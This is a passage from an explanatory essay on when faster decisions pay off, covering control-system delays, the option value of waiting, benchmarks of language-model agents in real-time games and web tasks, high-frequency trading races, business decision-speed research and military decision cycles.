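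Experts do slightly better than the formula allows. Milton, Meyer and colleagues (2016), in *Control at stability's edge minimizes energetic costs*, trained students to balance real sticks and studied six who became very good at it. They measured reaction time by blocking the balancer's view for half a second and timing the first correction after it returned. The delay was about 0.23 seconds, for which the formula gives a shortest stick of 0.39 metres, yet two of the experts kept a 0.32-metre stick up for four minutes. Doing that through faster reactions alone would have required a delay of 0.21 seconds. Milton and colleagues think the brain probably predicts where the stick will be by the time the hand moves. Nobody balanced a stick shorter than 0.2 metres, so there was still a limit even with prediction.

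### Slow actuators and noisy sensors

An actuator is the part of a machine that carries out a command, such as a motor or a hydraulic ram. It often limits control more than the computer does, though it can be hard to tell which of the two is the limit. One example is the X-29, an American research aircraft with forward-swept wings, which two engineers examined decades apart.

The X-29 was unstable by design. When its nose rose, the extra lift acted ahead of the centre of gravity and pushed the nose up further. In some conditions the tilt could grow at a rate of p = 6 per second, which Stein likens to balancing a one-foot stick. The pilot therefore needed a computer. Stein estimated that the aircraft's equipment could follow commands faithfully up to Ωₐ = 40 radians per second, and the designers wanted good control up to about Ω₁ = 3. With these numbers, an extension of Bode's result to unstable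 systems sets a minimum for the worst amplification of disturbances:

exp[(πp + Ω₁)/Ωₐ] = exp[(6π + 3)/40] ≈ 1.7

That was too high to guarantee the usual military safety margin. Several teams tried and failed to design a controller that met the standard. The X-29 flew only because it received an exemption. Stein's rule of thumb is that Ωₐ should be at least ten times p.

Stein thought that the figure of 40 radians per second came from the flexing of the airframe and the sampling rate of the flight computer. Grauer (2025), in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, checked this against detailed models and NASA documents. The airframe started to flex only at about 70 radians per second, and the computer ran each control law 40 times a second, which was fast enough. The main limit was the hydraulic actuators, which lagged by about a twentieth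 of a second. The control law partly compensated for this lag, raising the usable range from about 25 to 40 radians per second. A faster computer would probably have helped little. Grauer also found that Stein's method gives useful insight but isn't precise enough to set limits for an actual design.

Signal travel time inside a machine rarely causes comparable delays. If a machine is one metre long and its signals travel at 200,000 kilometres a second, the earlier formula, 2Lf/v, gives a wait of 30 cycles for a 3-gigahertz processor. The lag of the X-29's actuators would last about 150 million cycles on the same processor.

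Actuators also have a top speed. A prototype of the Gripen, a Swedish fighter, crashed on landing in February 1989. Media reports that Stein cites blamed how its control laws behaved when the control surfaces could not move any faster. In Stein's simulation of the X-29, the aircraft responds normally to small commands, but once the surfaces reach their top speed, a slightly larger command makes it diverge.

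Sensor noise causes a different problem. A controller can estimate speed by subtracting one position from the next and dividing by the time between them. If each reading has the same random error, taking readings ten times as often makes the error in speed ten times as large. The usual remedy is to average readings or compare ones further apart, which adds delay. In their experiment, Kovacs and colleagues needed the acceleration of the mouse, but successive positions gave too noisy a result, so they compared positions three readings apart. Of the computer's 122 milliseconds of delay, this filtering added 50, the screen's response added 64, and waiting for the next reading added about 8 on average. Reading the mouse ten times as often, with everything else unchanged, would have removed only about 7 milliseconds. Automatic Control LTH's *Lecture 7 FRTN10 Multivariable Control* (2019) lists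 measurement noise, errors in the model and limits on the control signal as reasons why a controller can act only so fast.

### The value of waiting for news

Someone balancing a stick sees its new position almost at once, but for many other decisions the important evidence arrives months or years later. Sandberg warns that fast decisions may not be better, because they may rest on little data. This risk is greatest when a decision is hard to undo.

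Suppose a company can build a plant for 100. The plant will be worth either 160 or 60, with equal odds, and the company will learn which in a year. If it builds now, it gains 10 on average, the expected value of 110 minus the cost of 100. If it waits, it builds only when the news is good, so it has an even chance of gaining 60 a year from now. That averages 30, which is worth about 27 today at a discount rate of 10%. Building now is profitable on average, but waiting is worth more because it keeps open the option not to build if the news is bad.

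Small changes to the example show what matters:

| Version of the example | Build now | Wait for the news |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 10 | 27.3 |
| The company takes another month to decide after the news | 10 | 27.1 |
| The news arrives after six months | 10 | 28.6 |
| The company can get its 100 back after a year if the news is bad | 25.5 | 27.3 |
| Waiting lowers the better value from 160 to 115 | 10 | 6.8 |
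| A rival has a 70% chance of taking the site within the year | 10 | 8.2 |

Waiting at all is worth 17 to the company here, while getting the news six months sooner is worth 1.3 and deciding instantly rather than in a month is worth 0.2. A refund removes most of the reason to wait because the company can then correct a mistake.

The economists Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel analysed this kind of choice in 1986, and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later wrote a standard textbook on it. In a simple version of the theory, the value of a project drifts at random, and the investor can start at any time. The best policy is to wait until the value reaches β/(β − 1) times the cost, where

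β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²}

Here r is the interest rate, σ measures how much the project's value fluctuates in a year, and δ is the yearly income the investor misses by waiting, as a share of that value. If r and δ are both 4% and σ is 20%, then β is 2, and the investor should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. If δ is 20% instead, the investor should wait only until the project is worth 1.12 times its cost.

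### When waiting costs too much

In the last two rows of the table, acting now is better than waiting. Waiting for news is no longer better once the delay pushes the better value below 122, or once the rival's chance of taking the site exceeds about 63%. The company only has to judge which side of each threshold it is on, without knowing the exact value or chance.

Waiting can also be a mistake because the damage grows. Suppose that the operator of a pipeline sees a drop in pressure, which has a probability p of being a leak. Shutting the pipeline costs C. An inspection would settle the question in a day, but a real leak would do damage D in the meantime. Shutting down at once costs C, while waiting costs p(C + D) on average. Waiting is therefore better only if

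D < C(1 − p)/p

With even odds, the operator should wait if a day's leak would do less damage than a shutdown costs. A faster inspection makes waiting more attractive because it reduces D. Thinking faster about the same pressure reading helps only if it improves the estimate of p or if deciding would otherwise take much of the day.

Suppose a shutdown costs 10, a day's leak would do 30 of damage, and there is an even chance of a leak. Shutting down immediately costs 10, while waiting costs ½(10 + 30), or 20, on average, so shutting down is better. But the operator may be able to lower the pressure during the inspection. If that costs 2 and prevents nine-tenths of the damage, the average cost is 2 + ½(10 + 3), or 8.5, which is less than either. Acting quickly is better here even though the evidence arrives slowly, because lowering the pressure is cheap and easy to undo, and the operator can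 wait for the inspector's report before deciding whether to shut down.

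## Experiments that change the speed of the environment

Computer games are convenient for testing the value of fast decisions because a program can run them at any speed or pause them while the agent thinks. Since 2025, several groups have used games and simulated websites to measure how much worse language models perform when the environment keeps running while they think.

### Paused, live and token clocks

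The experiments differ in whether the game keeps running while the model chooses its next move. Under a paused clock, the game stops until the model answers, so thinking takes no game time. Under a live clock, the game continues in real time, usually with the last command still in effect. For example, Mario keeps running towards an enemy until a new command makes him jump. A score under a live clock therefore depends on the chips and network as well as the model, and the same model could score higher on faster hardware.

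A token clock removes this dependence. The game advances by a fixed amount for every token the model generates, however long the token really takes. Tang and colleagues write the delay before an action as

Δt = n/(Bf)

Here n is the number of tokens the model generates before it acts, f is the number of screenshots it receives per simulated second, and B is the number of tokens that correspond to the interval between two screenshots. With one screenshot per simulated second and B = 64, an answer of 640 tokens takes effect 10 simulated seconds after the screenshot it was based on.

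Running the same model under all three clocks helps separate the causes of failure. If it does worse under the token clock than under the paused one, it is reasoning for too long. If it does worse still under the live clock, the likely cause is slow hardware or a slow connection. The token clock is biased against small models, however, because it advances by the same amount per token for every model, although small models usually generate tokens faster.

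### Planning and reacting

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* describes an experiment with three games in which time is measured in tokens. In Freeway, the agent crosses a road between moving cars. In Snake, it eats apples that soon disappear. In Overcooked, it makes soup with a partner that follows its own plan. Each game advanced one step every 32,000, 16,000, 8,000 or 4,000 tokens. An agent with no answer ready kept going in the same direction or, in Overcooked, stood still.

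The researchers built three agents from two DeepSeek models. The planning agent used R1, which reasons at length, and let it think through several steps of the game before carrying out a series of moves. The reactive agent used V3, which answers briefly, and chose one move per step. The combined agent ran both models at once. Towards the end of each step, V3 read whatever R1 had written so far, looked at the current state of the game and chose a move. These are the average scores at medium difficulty, on a scale from 0 to 1:

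| Tokens per step | Planning agent | Reactive agent | Combined agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.90 |
| 16,000 | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.58 |

The reactive agent's score stays the same because its answers always fit into one step. Most of the planning agent's decline happens between 16,000 and 8,000 tokens, but the drop comes at different points in different games. In Snake, its score had already fallen from 0.96 to 0.40 by 16,000 tokens. In Overcooked, its score was still perfect at 16,000 and then fell to 0.09.

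The researchers also made the games harder while keeping the pace at 8,000 tokens per step. The reactive agent's score fell from 0.89 to 0.15, and the combined agent's from 0.88 to 0.50. A brief answer is enough to reach the nearest apple, but it may leave the snake with no way out afterwards.

The combined agent did best overall, but the planning agent beat it in Snake at the slowest pace, by 0.96 to 0.83. Adding a quick judgment may do some harm when there is time to think everything through. An agent that cut R1 off when its time ran out did far worse, averaging 0.01, mostly because the interrupted reasoning contained no usable move.

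R1 could also write a short program that then chose every move almost instantly. In Freeway, where a simple search finds a safe route, the program scored 0.70 at 8,000 tokens per step, while R1's own plans scored 0.23. In Snake, which has no such simple solution, the program scored only 0.18.

To check the token clock, the researchers repeated the comparison in wall-clock time, and the combined agent again won all three games. Each step lasted six minutes, roughly the time DeepSeek's service needed to generate 8,000 tokens. This was still too fast for the planning agent in the snake game, where it scored 0.04.

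### A slow strong model and a fast weaker one

*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses games that run closer to the speeds people play at. Its 180 tasks cover six games: Mario, Snake, Tetris, an obstacle run called Temple, a river shooting game, and a game in which a bird flaps through gaps between pipes. The agent receives a text description of the game and chooses from a list of legal actions. Scores range from 0 to 100 and measure progress towards a fixed target in each game.

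Pan and colleagues compared GPT-6.1-sol, a strong reasoning model that took 19 seconds per answer on average, with Jev, which took about half a second. Jev belongs to a class known as decision models, which choose among given options instead of writing text. These are the averages over the six games:

| Clock | GPT-6.1-sol | Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Paused | 43.9 | 28.3 |
| Live | 1.5 | 13.5 |
| Live, 1.5 times as fast | 1.5 | 10.9 |
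| Live, twice as fast | 1.5 | 6.6 |

When the games paused for each answer, GPT-6.1-sol won all of them except the river one. When they kept running, it averaged 1.51 and Jev averaged 13.51. Speeding up the games further made almost no difference to GPT-6.1-sol because its scores were already so low. In Snake, the snake moves 1.5 times a second. GPT-6.1-sol typically took 14 seconds to answer, by which time the snake had moved 21 times. Jev typically answered in a third of a second, which is half the time between moves.

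Quick answers did not guarantee a good score. Ten of the models that Pan and colleagues tested answered in under a second on average, and their live scores ranged from 1.65 to 16.62. The fastest of them took 0.25 seconds and scored 7.42, while the highest-scoring took 0.82 seconds. The latter was the larger of two versions of StartLux, another decision model. Which version scored higher depended on the game. In Snake, the larger version took 0.86 seconds per answer, longer than the 0.67 seconds between moves, and scored 2.4. The smaller version took 0.24 seconds and scored 21.5. In Tetris, a piece falls through many rows before it lands, so the larger version had time to answer, and it scored 33.1 compared with 7.9 for the smaller one.

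An agent may also need some time to spare. When Snake ran 1.5 times as fast, Jev's score fell from 15.0 to 2.5, even though each move lasted 0.44 seconds and Jev typically answered in 0.33 seconds. At normal speed, about one in twenty of Jev's answers took 0.44 seconds or more. One late turn can kill the snake, so its slowest answers probably caused much of the drop.

### Lessons from the slow model

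GPT-6.1-sol is too slow to play these games live, but it can think for as long as it likes between them. Pan and colleagues therefore used it as a teacher for Jev. One round of teaching has four steps:

1. Jev plays ten practice tasks per game under the live clock, and GPT-6.1-sol studies where it fails.
2. GPT-6.1-sol goes back to saved moments in those games and tries other moves with the game paused or slowed down.
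3. It writes short instructions, Jev tries them out at full speed, and GPT-6.1-sol revises them.
4. Jev plays ten other tasks per game with the final instructions and adopts them only if its average score improves.

The next round starts with the remaining failures. The instructions are simple. In Mario, Jev learned to release the jump button before jumping again. In Snake, it learned to check the turn after the next one and keep an escape route open.

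After two rounds, Jev's average on a separate set of test tasks rose from 13.51 to 24.19, with gains in all six games. Jev ran without calling GPT-6.1-sol during these tests. The combined agent in the DeepSeek experiment gets the slow model's advice during the game, while Jev gets it beforehand, but in both cases the fast model never has to wait for the slow one.

Practice seems to matter more than advice alone. Jev scored 19.35 after one round in which both it and the teacher practised, 14.14 when only the teacher practised, and 13.07 when only Jev did. When GPT-6.1-sol wrote instructions from the recorded failures without any practice, Jev scored 13.08, slightly worse than before. Pan and colleagues did not equalise the total amount of practice, so some of the benefit of combining the two kinds may come from practising more.

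The same instructions raised the smaller StartLux model's average score from 12.2 to 25.1. About four-fifths of that gain came from Temple. The larger model improved from 16.6 to 20.4 on average but got worse at Tetris and Temple.

Even with lessons, Jev scored lower in the live games than it had without lessons when the games waited (28.3). The method also requires that the teacher be able to pause the environment, rewind it and try again. Pan and colleagues point out that physical or irreversible tasks may not allow this.

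### When extra reasoning costs too much time

Tang and colleagues tested 12 models on 20 games and 30 web tasks, such as bidding in a live auction or booking a cinema seat. The models received one screenshot a second. GPT-6-Astra, the best model, completed 44% of the tasks in its best run under the live clock.

Six of the models also worked under the other two clocks, at both a low and a high setting for how much the model reasons before it acts. Under the paused clock, where thinking takes no time, more reasoning raised the share of tasks Claude Opus 5 completed from 62% to 70%. It lowered that share from 44% to 30% under the token clock and from 18% to 14% under the live clock. For Kimi K3, however, more reasoning raised the share under the token clock from 24% to 36%.

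Extra reasoning can lose a game when moves are timed. In one test using Gomoku, a five-in-a-row board game, each move had a limit of 10 seconds. Gemini 3.8 Flash mentioned the limit in its reasoning but kept rechecking coordinates. It spent 1,501 tokens and 12.5 seconds on its first move and ran out of time.

Tang and colleagues also relaxed the token clock in stages, with reasoning at the low setting. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed, depending on how many tokens it could generate per simulated second:

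| Model | 32 tokens | 64 tokens | 128 tokens | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30 | 44 | 56 | 62 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56 | 54 | 58 | 60 |
| Kimi K3 | 22 | 24 | 58 | 60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 | 34 | 32 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 4 | 2 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 8 | 22 | 18 | 16 |

Small differences in this table mean little, since one task is worth 2 percentage points and repeated runs can vary. Under the live clock, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 16%, 14% and 24% of the tasks in three identical runs. The large differences are more informative. Kimi K3's success rate more than doubled between 64 and 128 tokens per second, then barely rose at higher speeds. Gemini 3.8 Flash was close to its best at 32 tokens per second.

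With unlimited tokens, these models still failed between 38% and 84% of the tasks. At the high reasoning setting, the two best failed 30%. Most of these failures probably reflect poor decisions, although pausing the clock doesn't remove every timing problem. The game still advances by a second between screenshots, and an enemy can change direction in that second.

Failures under the live clock also had mixed causes. Tang and colleagues had an AI model review the records of each failed attempt, and it assigned a main cause to 2,326 of them. It attributed 41% to timing problems: reasoning for too long, missing a change on the screen, acting when it was better to wait, or waiting when it was better to act. It classed another 21% as attempts the agent hadn't finished, some because of slow service, and attributed 16% to errors in using the mouse or keyboard.

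The 27 human participants succeeded in 72.0% of their attempts at the games, compared with 31.7% for the best AI agent. On the web tasks they succeeded in only 7.3%, compared with 52.2% for GPT-6-Astra. Tang and colleagues suggest that people need more time to make sense of unfamiliar rules, whereas the agents interpret detailed instructions quickly. People acted more often than the agents in both kinds of task, but in the web tasks an action every few seconds was often enough, and understanding the task mattered more.

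### The best balance depends on the task

In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed the speed of the agent instead of the environment. They used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Larger models generally decide better but more slowly. The researchers also stored some parameters with fewer digits, which makes a model faster but less accurate.

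In a simulated stock market, a lightly compressed version of the largest model performed best, gaining 26.5% in a day at 713 milliseconds per decision. Without compression, the same model took 1,302 milliseconds and gained 17.2%. With more compression, it took 623 milliseconds and gained only 12.9%. A model half the size lost money at every speed tested, and its loss grew from 3.3% at 619 milliseconds to 7.3% at 386. These returns come from one day's prices for two companies and a simple rule that gives faster agents better prices, so they are no guide to profits in a real market.

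In the fighting game Street Fighter, a 3-billion-parameter model that took 195 milliseconds did best. The 7-billion-parameter model lost to it on speed, at 354 milliseconds, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model was faster still, at 142 milliseconds, but played badly. The game allows only about five actions a second, so answering in less than 200 milliseconds brings no advantage. Kang and colleagues compressed the 3-billion-parameter model step by step and let each version fight the uncompressed one:

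| Time per decision (milliseconds) | Share of fights won |
|---|---|
| 222 | 72.5% |
| 207 | 77.5% |
| 200 | 80.0% |
| 192 | 62.5% |
| 178 | 12.5% |
| 153 | 0% |

Performance peaked when the model's speed matched the pace of the game. Each further step of compression made its decisions worse without giving it extra moves.

### Once the agent keeps pace

As with the airbag and the weather forecast, extra speed helped mainly near a threshold, here the pace of the game. GPT-6.1-sol was far too slow to reach it and scored about 1.5 at all three live speeds, so even halving the pace of the fastest games did not help it. The planning agent crossed the threshold between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens per step. Among agents that kept pace with a little time to spare, decision quality accounted for most of the remaining differences.

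In an environment that responds slowly, even a slow agent is well past this threshold. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) studied such environments in *Timely Machine*, using four text adventure games, including Zork. The games did not change while the model was thinking, but the total time was limited, so the number of rounds an agent could play was roughly the time available divided by the length of its decision cycle.

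Suppose a small model takes 1 second to choose each move, a large one takes 4, and each has 1,000 seconds to play. If the game responds instantly, the small model makes 1,000 moves and the large one makes 250. If each response takes 50 seconds, the small model completes 19 moves and the large one 18. The small model still chooses moves four times as fast, but completes only one more.

Ma and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, with either no added delay or a delay of about 2, 10 or 50 seconds per action. When the game Detective responded instantly and the time limit was between 50 and 120 seconds, the 8-billion-parameter model beat the two larger ones. With 50-second delays, the largest model did best in all four games. The three smallest models did worse than the larger ones at every delay, because their extra moves didn't make up for poor choices. This is close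 to a direct test of the claim that speed matters little when the wait is long and there is no competition. A cleaner test would run the same model at two speeds, since large and small models also differ in how well they decide.

*LiveCraft* (Xie, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI agents in the building and survival game Minecraft, on tasks with time limits of 2 to 10 hours. In one version, the agents had tools that described their surroundings in text and carried out simple actions such as mining a block. On maps that tolerate slow decisions, these agents averaged 28.0 out of 100 when the game kept running while they thought and 25.9 when it paused. On maps with timed jumps, falls or fights, they scored at most 5 with the game running and 11.2 with it paused.

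Extra time helped much less when the agents had to work from screenshots with a keyboard and mouse. Pausing the game raised their average score on eight survival tasks from about 21 to 24, compared with a rise from 41 to 68 for agents with tools. None of the agents using screenshots completed a survival task at full, half or quarter speed, or with the game paused. They had trouble recognizing what was on the screen and navigating, and more time to think did little to help. The comparison may understate the value of pausing because the time limits counted wall-clock time. The paused screenshot runs covered only 3 to 19 minutes of game time on average, while the live ones covered 23 to 107 minutes.

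Most of the other tests last only minutes, and a typical action in any of them is a key press, a click or a choice from a short list. Apart from Minecraft, they show little about how speed affects a project that runs for hours. No experiment here has an environment that takes days to return a result. The longest delay Ma and colleagues added was 50 seconds, while the cells in the earlier example take 160 hours to grow, more than 11,000 times as long. The claim that fast decisions gain little in such cases is based on the arithmetic of the decision cycle and on measurements of how long the real processes take.

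## Speed relative to rivals in trading, business and war

In a contest, a faster decision can be worth a lot even if deciding takes up very little of the cycle. In most countries, for example, a patent goes to whoever files first. Suppose two companies each spend five years on the same invention and finish it on the same day. One needs a week to prepare its application and the other needs a month. Those three weeks are about 1% of the project, but the faster company gets the whole patent. If the slower company cut its preparation time to six days, it would get the patent instead, even though its rival still took only a week.

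Stock traders compete in this way hundreds of times a day over the shares of a single large company, and often win or lose by a few millionths of a second.

### The race for a stale price

Most large exchanges trade continuously. Each keeps a list of standing offers to buy and sell, and its computer handles incoming messages one at a time, in order of arrival. Many of the offers come from market makers, firms that are always willing to buy and to sell. They earn the spread, the gap between their buying and selling prices.

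Suppose a market maker offers 1,000 shares of a fund that tracks the US stock index at $100.00 each. Index futures, which are contracts on the same index, jump in Chicago, and the fund is now worth $100.05 a share. The market maker tries to cancel its stale offer, while five other firms that saw the same jump send orders to buy. If all six firms are equally fast, each firm's message has a one-in-six chance of arriving first, so the market maker loses $50 five times out of six. To cover such losses, it has to charge a wider spread, which ordinary investors pay.

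Traders call this latency arbitrage. It needs no private information, because everyone sees the jump in Chicago at almost the same moment. A firm that became a microsecond (a millionth of a second) faster than the other five would win nearly every race, and a lead of a whole second would win it hardly any more. Neither lead would change how fast the companies whose shares are in the fund make and sell things.

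Each firm therefore has a reason to buy faster equipment, but the advantages largely cancel out. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a review of research on trading, describes the result as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two firms share a yearly prize of 10, and faster equipment costs 3. If neither buys it, each gets 5. If only one does, it takes the whole prize and keeps 7, while the other gets nothing. Both firms therefore buy it, split the prize as before, and keep 2 each.

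### How much the races are worth

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied how traders raced to exploit price gaps between Chicago futures and a New York fund. The typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. The profit per opportunity hardly changed, so competition had only raised the speed a firm needed to win. They estimated that trading on these gaps was worth about $75 million a year.

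It was hard to go from one trade to the whole market, because public data record only orders that succeed. An order that arrives too late leaves no trace. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, solved this problem with the London Stock Exchange's own message records, which include failed attempts to trade or cancel. The records cover 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015 and contain about 2.2 billion messages. These are the main results for the FTSE 100, the hundred largest British companies:

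| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Races per stock per day | 537 |
| Most common gap between the winner and the first loser | 5–10 microseconds |
| Share of trading volume that takes place in races | 22% |
| Average value of a race | about £2 |
| Share of races won by the six most active firms | 82% |

Races in one stock are worth about £2 each, or little more than £1,000 a day. Aquilina and colleagues put the total across all stocks at about £60 million a year for the UK and about $5 billion a year for share trading worldwide. They also estimate that getting rid of the races would make trading 17% cheaper. This estimate compares race profits, which are 0.53 hundredths of a percent of the trading that takes place outside races, with the average spread that investors pay, which is just over 3 hundredths of a percent.

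The British figures are direct measurements, though they depend on how close together messages have to be to count as a race. The worldwide figure is extrapolated from nine weeks on one exchange, ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on that cutoff, and leaves out futures, currencies and bonds. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), a study of Chicago futures data, finds separate transactions within a few microseconds of each other. Races are the leading explanation, but the public data don't include the losing messages that would confirm it.

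Traders now compete for even smaller leads. Mosaic Finance, a French trading firm, complained that some competitors on the German derivatives exchange Eurex were sending streams of malformed data so they could start an order before they had finished receiving the news it responded to. Global Trading's *Eurex's frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say* reports that Mosaic's laboratory tests found a gain of up to 6.4 nanoseconds, in which light travels about two metres. According to Mosaic, this quadrupled a firm's chance of being first and may have cost other participants up to €100 million. Eurex said the practice complied with its rules, but in December 2025 it announced that its limits on the number of messages would cover such data from April 2026 (Eurex, 2025). A spokesman said this did not prohibit the practice.

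### Slowing the market's clock

Budish and colleagues proposed that exchanges replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then execute them together at a single price. Firms that reacted to the same news within that tenth of a second would have to compete on price. In the example above, the five buyers would bid the fund up towards $100.05, so the market maker would lose little even if its cancellation came too late.

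A lead would still help when news broke so close to the deadline that only the faster firm could meet it. With a lead of d and an interval of τ, the share of such cases is d/τ, or one in 10,000 for a lead of 10 microseconds and an interval of a tenth of a second. At the London rate of 537 races a day, the lead would matter about once every 19 trading days for each stock.

A speed bump works differently. The American exchange IEX sends every incoming order through a 38-mile coil of optical fibre, which adds 350 microseconds. This delay alone would not change which trader arrives first, but the prices IEX receives from other exchanges bypass the coil. Price data takes 185 to 341 microseconds to travel between the exchanges' data centres in New Jersey, so an order responding to a price change elsewhere needs at least 535 microseconds to reach IEX's trading computer. By then IEX has often received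 the new price and withdrawn or repriced the stale offer.

IEX has used this system for shares for years, and in September 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let it do the same for options. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, sued, but a federal appeals court rejected the challenge in May 2026 in *Citadel Securities LLC v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, in an opinion by Judge Robin Rosenbaum (2026). According to an earlier case about IEX's share trading, 24% of all trading on the exchange took place during the 0.007% of the day when its software detected that a price was about to change, which is under two seconds of a normal trading day.

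For options the evidence was thinner. Five market makers wrote to the SEC that latency arbitrage was a costly problem. One reported spending at least $10 million a year to reduce it, and another had left the business because of the cost of keeping up. The court only had to decide whether the SEC had acted reasonably, a lenient standard. Bloomberg Government's *Citadel Loses Challenge to SEC Approval of New Options Exchange* reports that the SEC itself acknowledged that the system directly benefits some market makers over other participants. IEX's options exchange opened on 2 October 2026, according to OCC (2026), the clearing house that settles its trades. Results from live trading should be better evidence than the letters.

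Batch auctions have spread mainly in Europe, where they run alongside continuous trading. ESMA (2026), the EU's markets regulator, found that continuous trading on public order books declined between 2022 and 2025, while trading in closing auctions, frequent batch auctions and banks' in-house systems grew. Cboe's *European Equities Q1 2026 Review* (2026) puts frequent batch auctions at 7.9% of European share trading in early 2026, up from 5.2% a year before. Cboe is their largest operator and advertises them as rewarding size over speed. ESMA's SMSG (2026), a panel that advises the regulator, warns against crediting new regulations for the growth too quickly and points to features such as a smaller advantage for faster traders. No rule requires traders to use these auctions, and firms can still compete on speed in continuous trading.

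A slower clock does not always protect the people who post prices. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) reviews research on trading pools on the Ethereum blockchain, which quote prices by formula. A pool can't cancel a stale quote, so it has to sell at the old price until a trade changes that price. Ethereum processes transactions in blocks twelve seconds apart, and faster blocks would reduce the pools' losses to arbitrage. The review also cites a model of conventional exchanges in which a faster exchange leads to wider spreads only if news is frequent compared with orders from ordinary investors.

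### Fast decisions in companies

Companies compete for customers, staff and sites, but a microsecond's advantage seldom decides who wins them. Management researchers have long asked whether quick strategic decisions make companies more successful.

Kathleen Eisenhardt's *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (1989) is the best-known study of decision speed in business. Eisenhardt interviewed the top management teams of eight companies in the microcomputer industry, where products and competitors were changing quickly. The fast teams made major decisions in less than four months, while the slowest took a year or more. The fast teams also used more current information and compared more alternatives at once, and their companies performed better.

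Eisenhardt studied only eight companies, all in one industry, so she could not test whether fast decisions help more where conditions change quickly. William Judge and Alex Miller tried to test this in *Antecedents and Outcomes of Decision Speed in Different Environmental Contexts* (1991), with 32 organisations in biotechnology, textiles and hospital care. Fast decisions were associated with better performance only in biotechnology, which they classed as the fast-moving industry.

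This fits the idea that the value of a quick decision depends on the environment, but the sample is too small to prove it. If the organisations were divided evenly, there were about 11 in each industry. A correlation based on 11 cases has to exceed 0.6 before it passes the usual test of significance. Even a fairly strong link between speed and performance in textiles or hospitals could easily have gone unnoticed. (It is also odd to call biotechnology fast-moving when its products take so long to develop. The industry's science and competition moved quickly, but its experiments did not.)

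Robert Baum and Stefan Wally surveyed a much larger sample of 318 chief executives for *Strategic Decision Speed and Firm Performance* (2003) and followed their companies from 1996 to 2000. Faster decisions predicted higher growth and profit later. With this many companies, a correlation of about 0.11 would pass the same test, so a statistically clear effect could still be small in practice. Unlike Judge and Miller, they modeled a changing industry as a cause of faster decisions, which then improve results. That could be true even if speed were equally valuable in slow industries.

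Cause and effect are hard to separate in all three studies. A successful company has money, good information and confident managers, and each of these makes it easier to decide quickly. Baum and Wally reduce the problem by measuring speed before performance, but a company that was well run in 1996 was probably still well run in 2000. A convincing test would need something that speeds up decisions in some companies but not others, for reasons unrelated to how well they are doing.

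Suppose one company takes 12 months to choose its next product and another takes 3. If the product then takes 6 months to develop, the faster company launches after 9 months and the slower one after 18. If development takes 60 months, they launch after 63 and 72 months, so the faster company takes only an eighth less time. Its lead is nine months in both cases, and that could still be worth a great deal if the first product on the market wins most of the customers.

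Fast decisions can also create a need for faster ones. Leslie Perlow, Gerardo Okhuysen and Nelson Repenning studied an internet start-up in *The Speed Trap* (2002) and concluded that its early emphasis on quick decisions had become one reason it needed to decide even faster, so the company had partly created the pace of its own surroundings.

### Boyd's decision cycle

The best-known military theory of speed comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot. In briefings from the 1970s onwards, notably *Patterns of Conflict*, Boyd described combat as a contest between two cycles of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, known as OODA loops. Orienting means making sense of what has been observed, and Boyd considered it the most important stage. In his theory, the faster side gets "inside" its opponent's cycle. By the time the opponent acts, the situation it was responding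 to has changed, and after several rounds it is confused as well as late.

Boyd drew on air combat in the Korean War. The Soviet-built MiG-15 could outclimb the American F-86, but the F-86 pilot had a better view and hydraulic controls, so he could notice changes and switch manoeuvres faster. In a dogfight every stage of the cycle takes seconds. A pilot who decides half a second sooner also turns about half a second sooner, and the turn immediately changes what the other pilot must do.

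The theory is harder to apply to an army. To keep an opponent's information out of date, a commander has to change the situation faster than the opponent can respond. Orders alone don't do that, because troops have to move and need fuel and ammunition when they arrive.

Suppose an army's staff needs one day to plan a move and the supplies need four days to reach the front, so each cycle takes five days. If an AI system cuts the planning to one minute, the cycle takes about four days, and in twenty days the army makes about five moves instead of four. An opponent that still plans for a day but has better roads, and moves its supplies in two and a half days, has a shorter cycle of three and a half days.

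The same minute of planning is worth much more when the action that follows is quick:

| What has to happen after the decision | Cycle with a day of planning | Cycle with a minute of planning | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies travel for four days | 5 days | 4 days | 1.25 |
| Supplies travel for one day | 2 days | 1 day | 2 |
| Loaded guns fire and observers report, in one hour | 25 hours | 61 minutes | 25 |

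Even in the four-day case, the fast staff can have an advantage. If the convoy reaches a fork in the road one day from the front, the fast staff can choose the branch using that morning's reports, which will be a day old when the supplies arrive. The slow staff's reports will be two days old by then. But if the slow staff can plan its next move while the convoy is still on the road, planning adds no time to its cycle, which is then also four days.

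### Targeting, air defence and supply

AI has already greatly sped up some military planning. In September 2025 Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force described an experiment in which officers took about 16 minutes to draw up three possible courses of action. An AI system produced ten in about eight seconds, though not all of them were workable. If aircraft then needed an hour to reach the target, faster planning would cut the total time from about 76 minutes to about 60.

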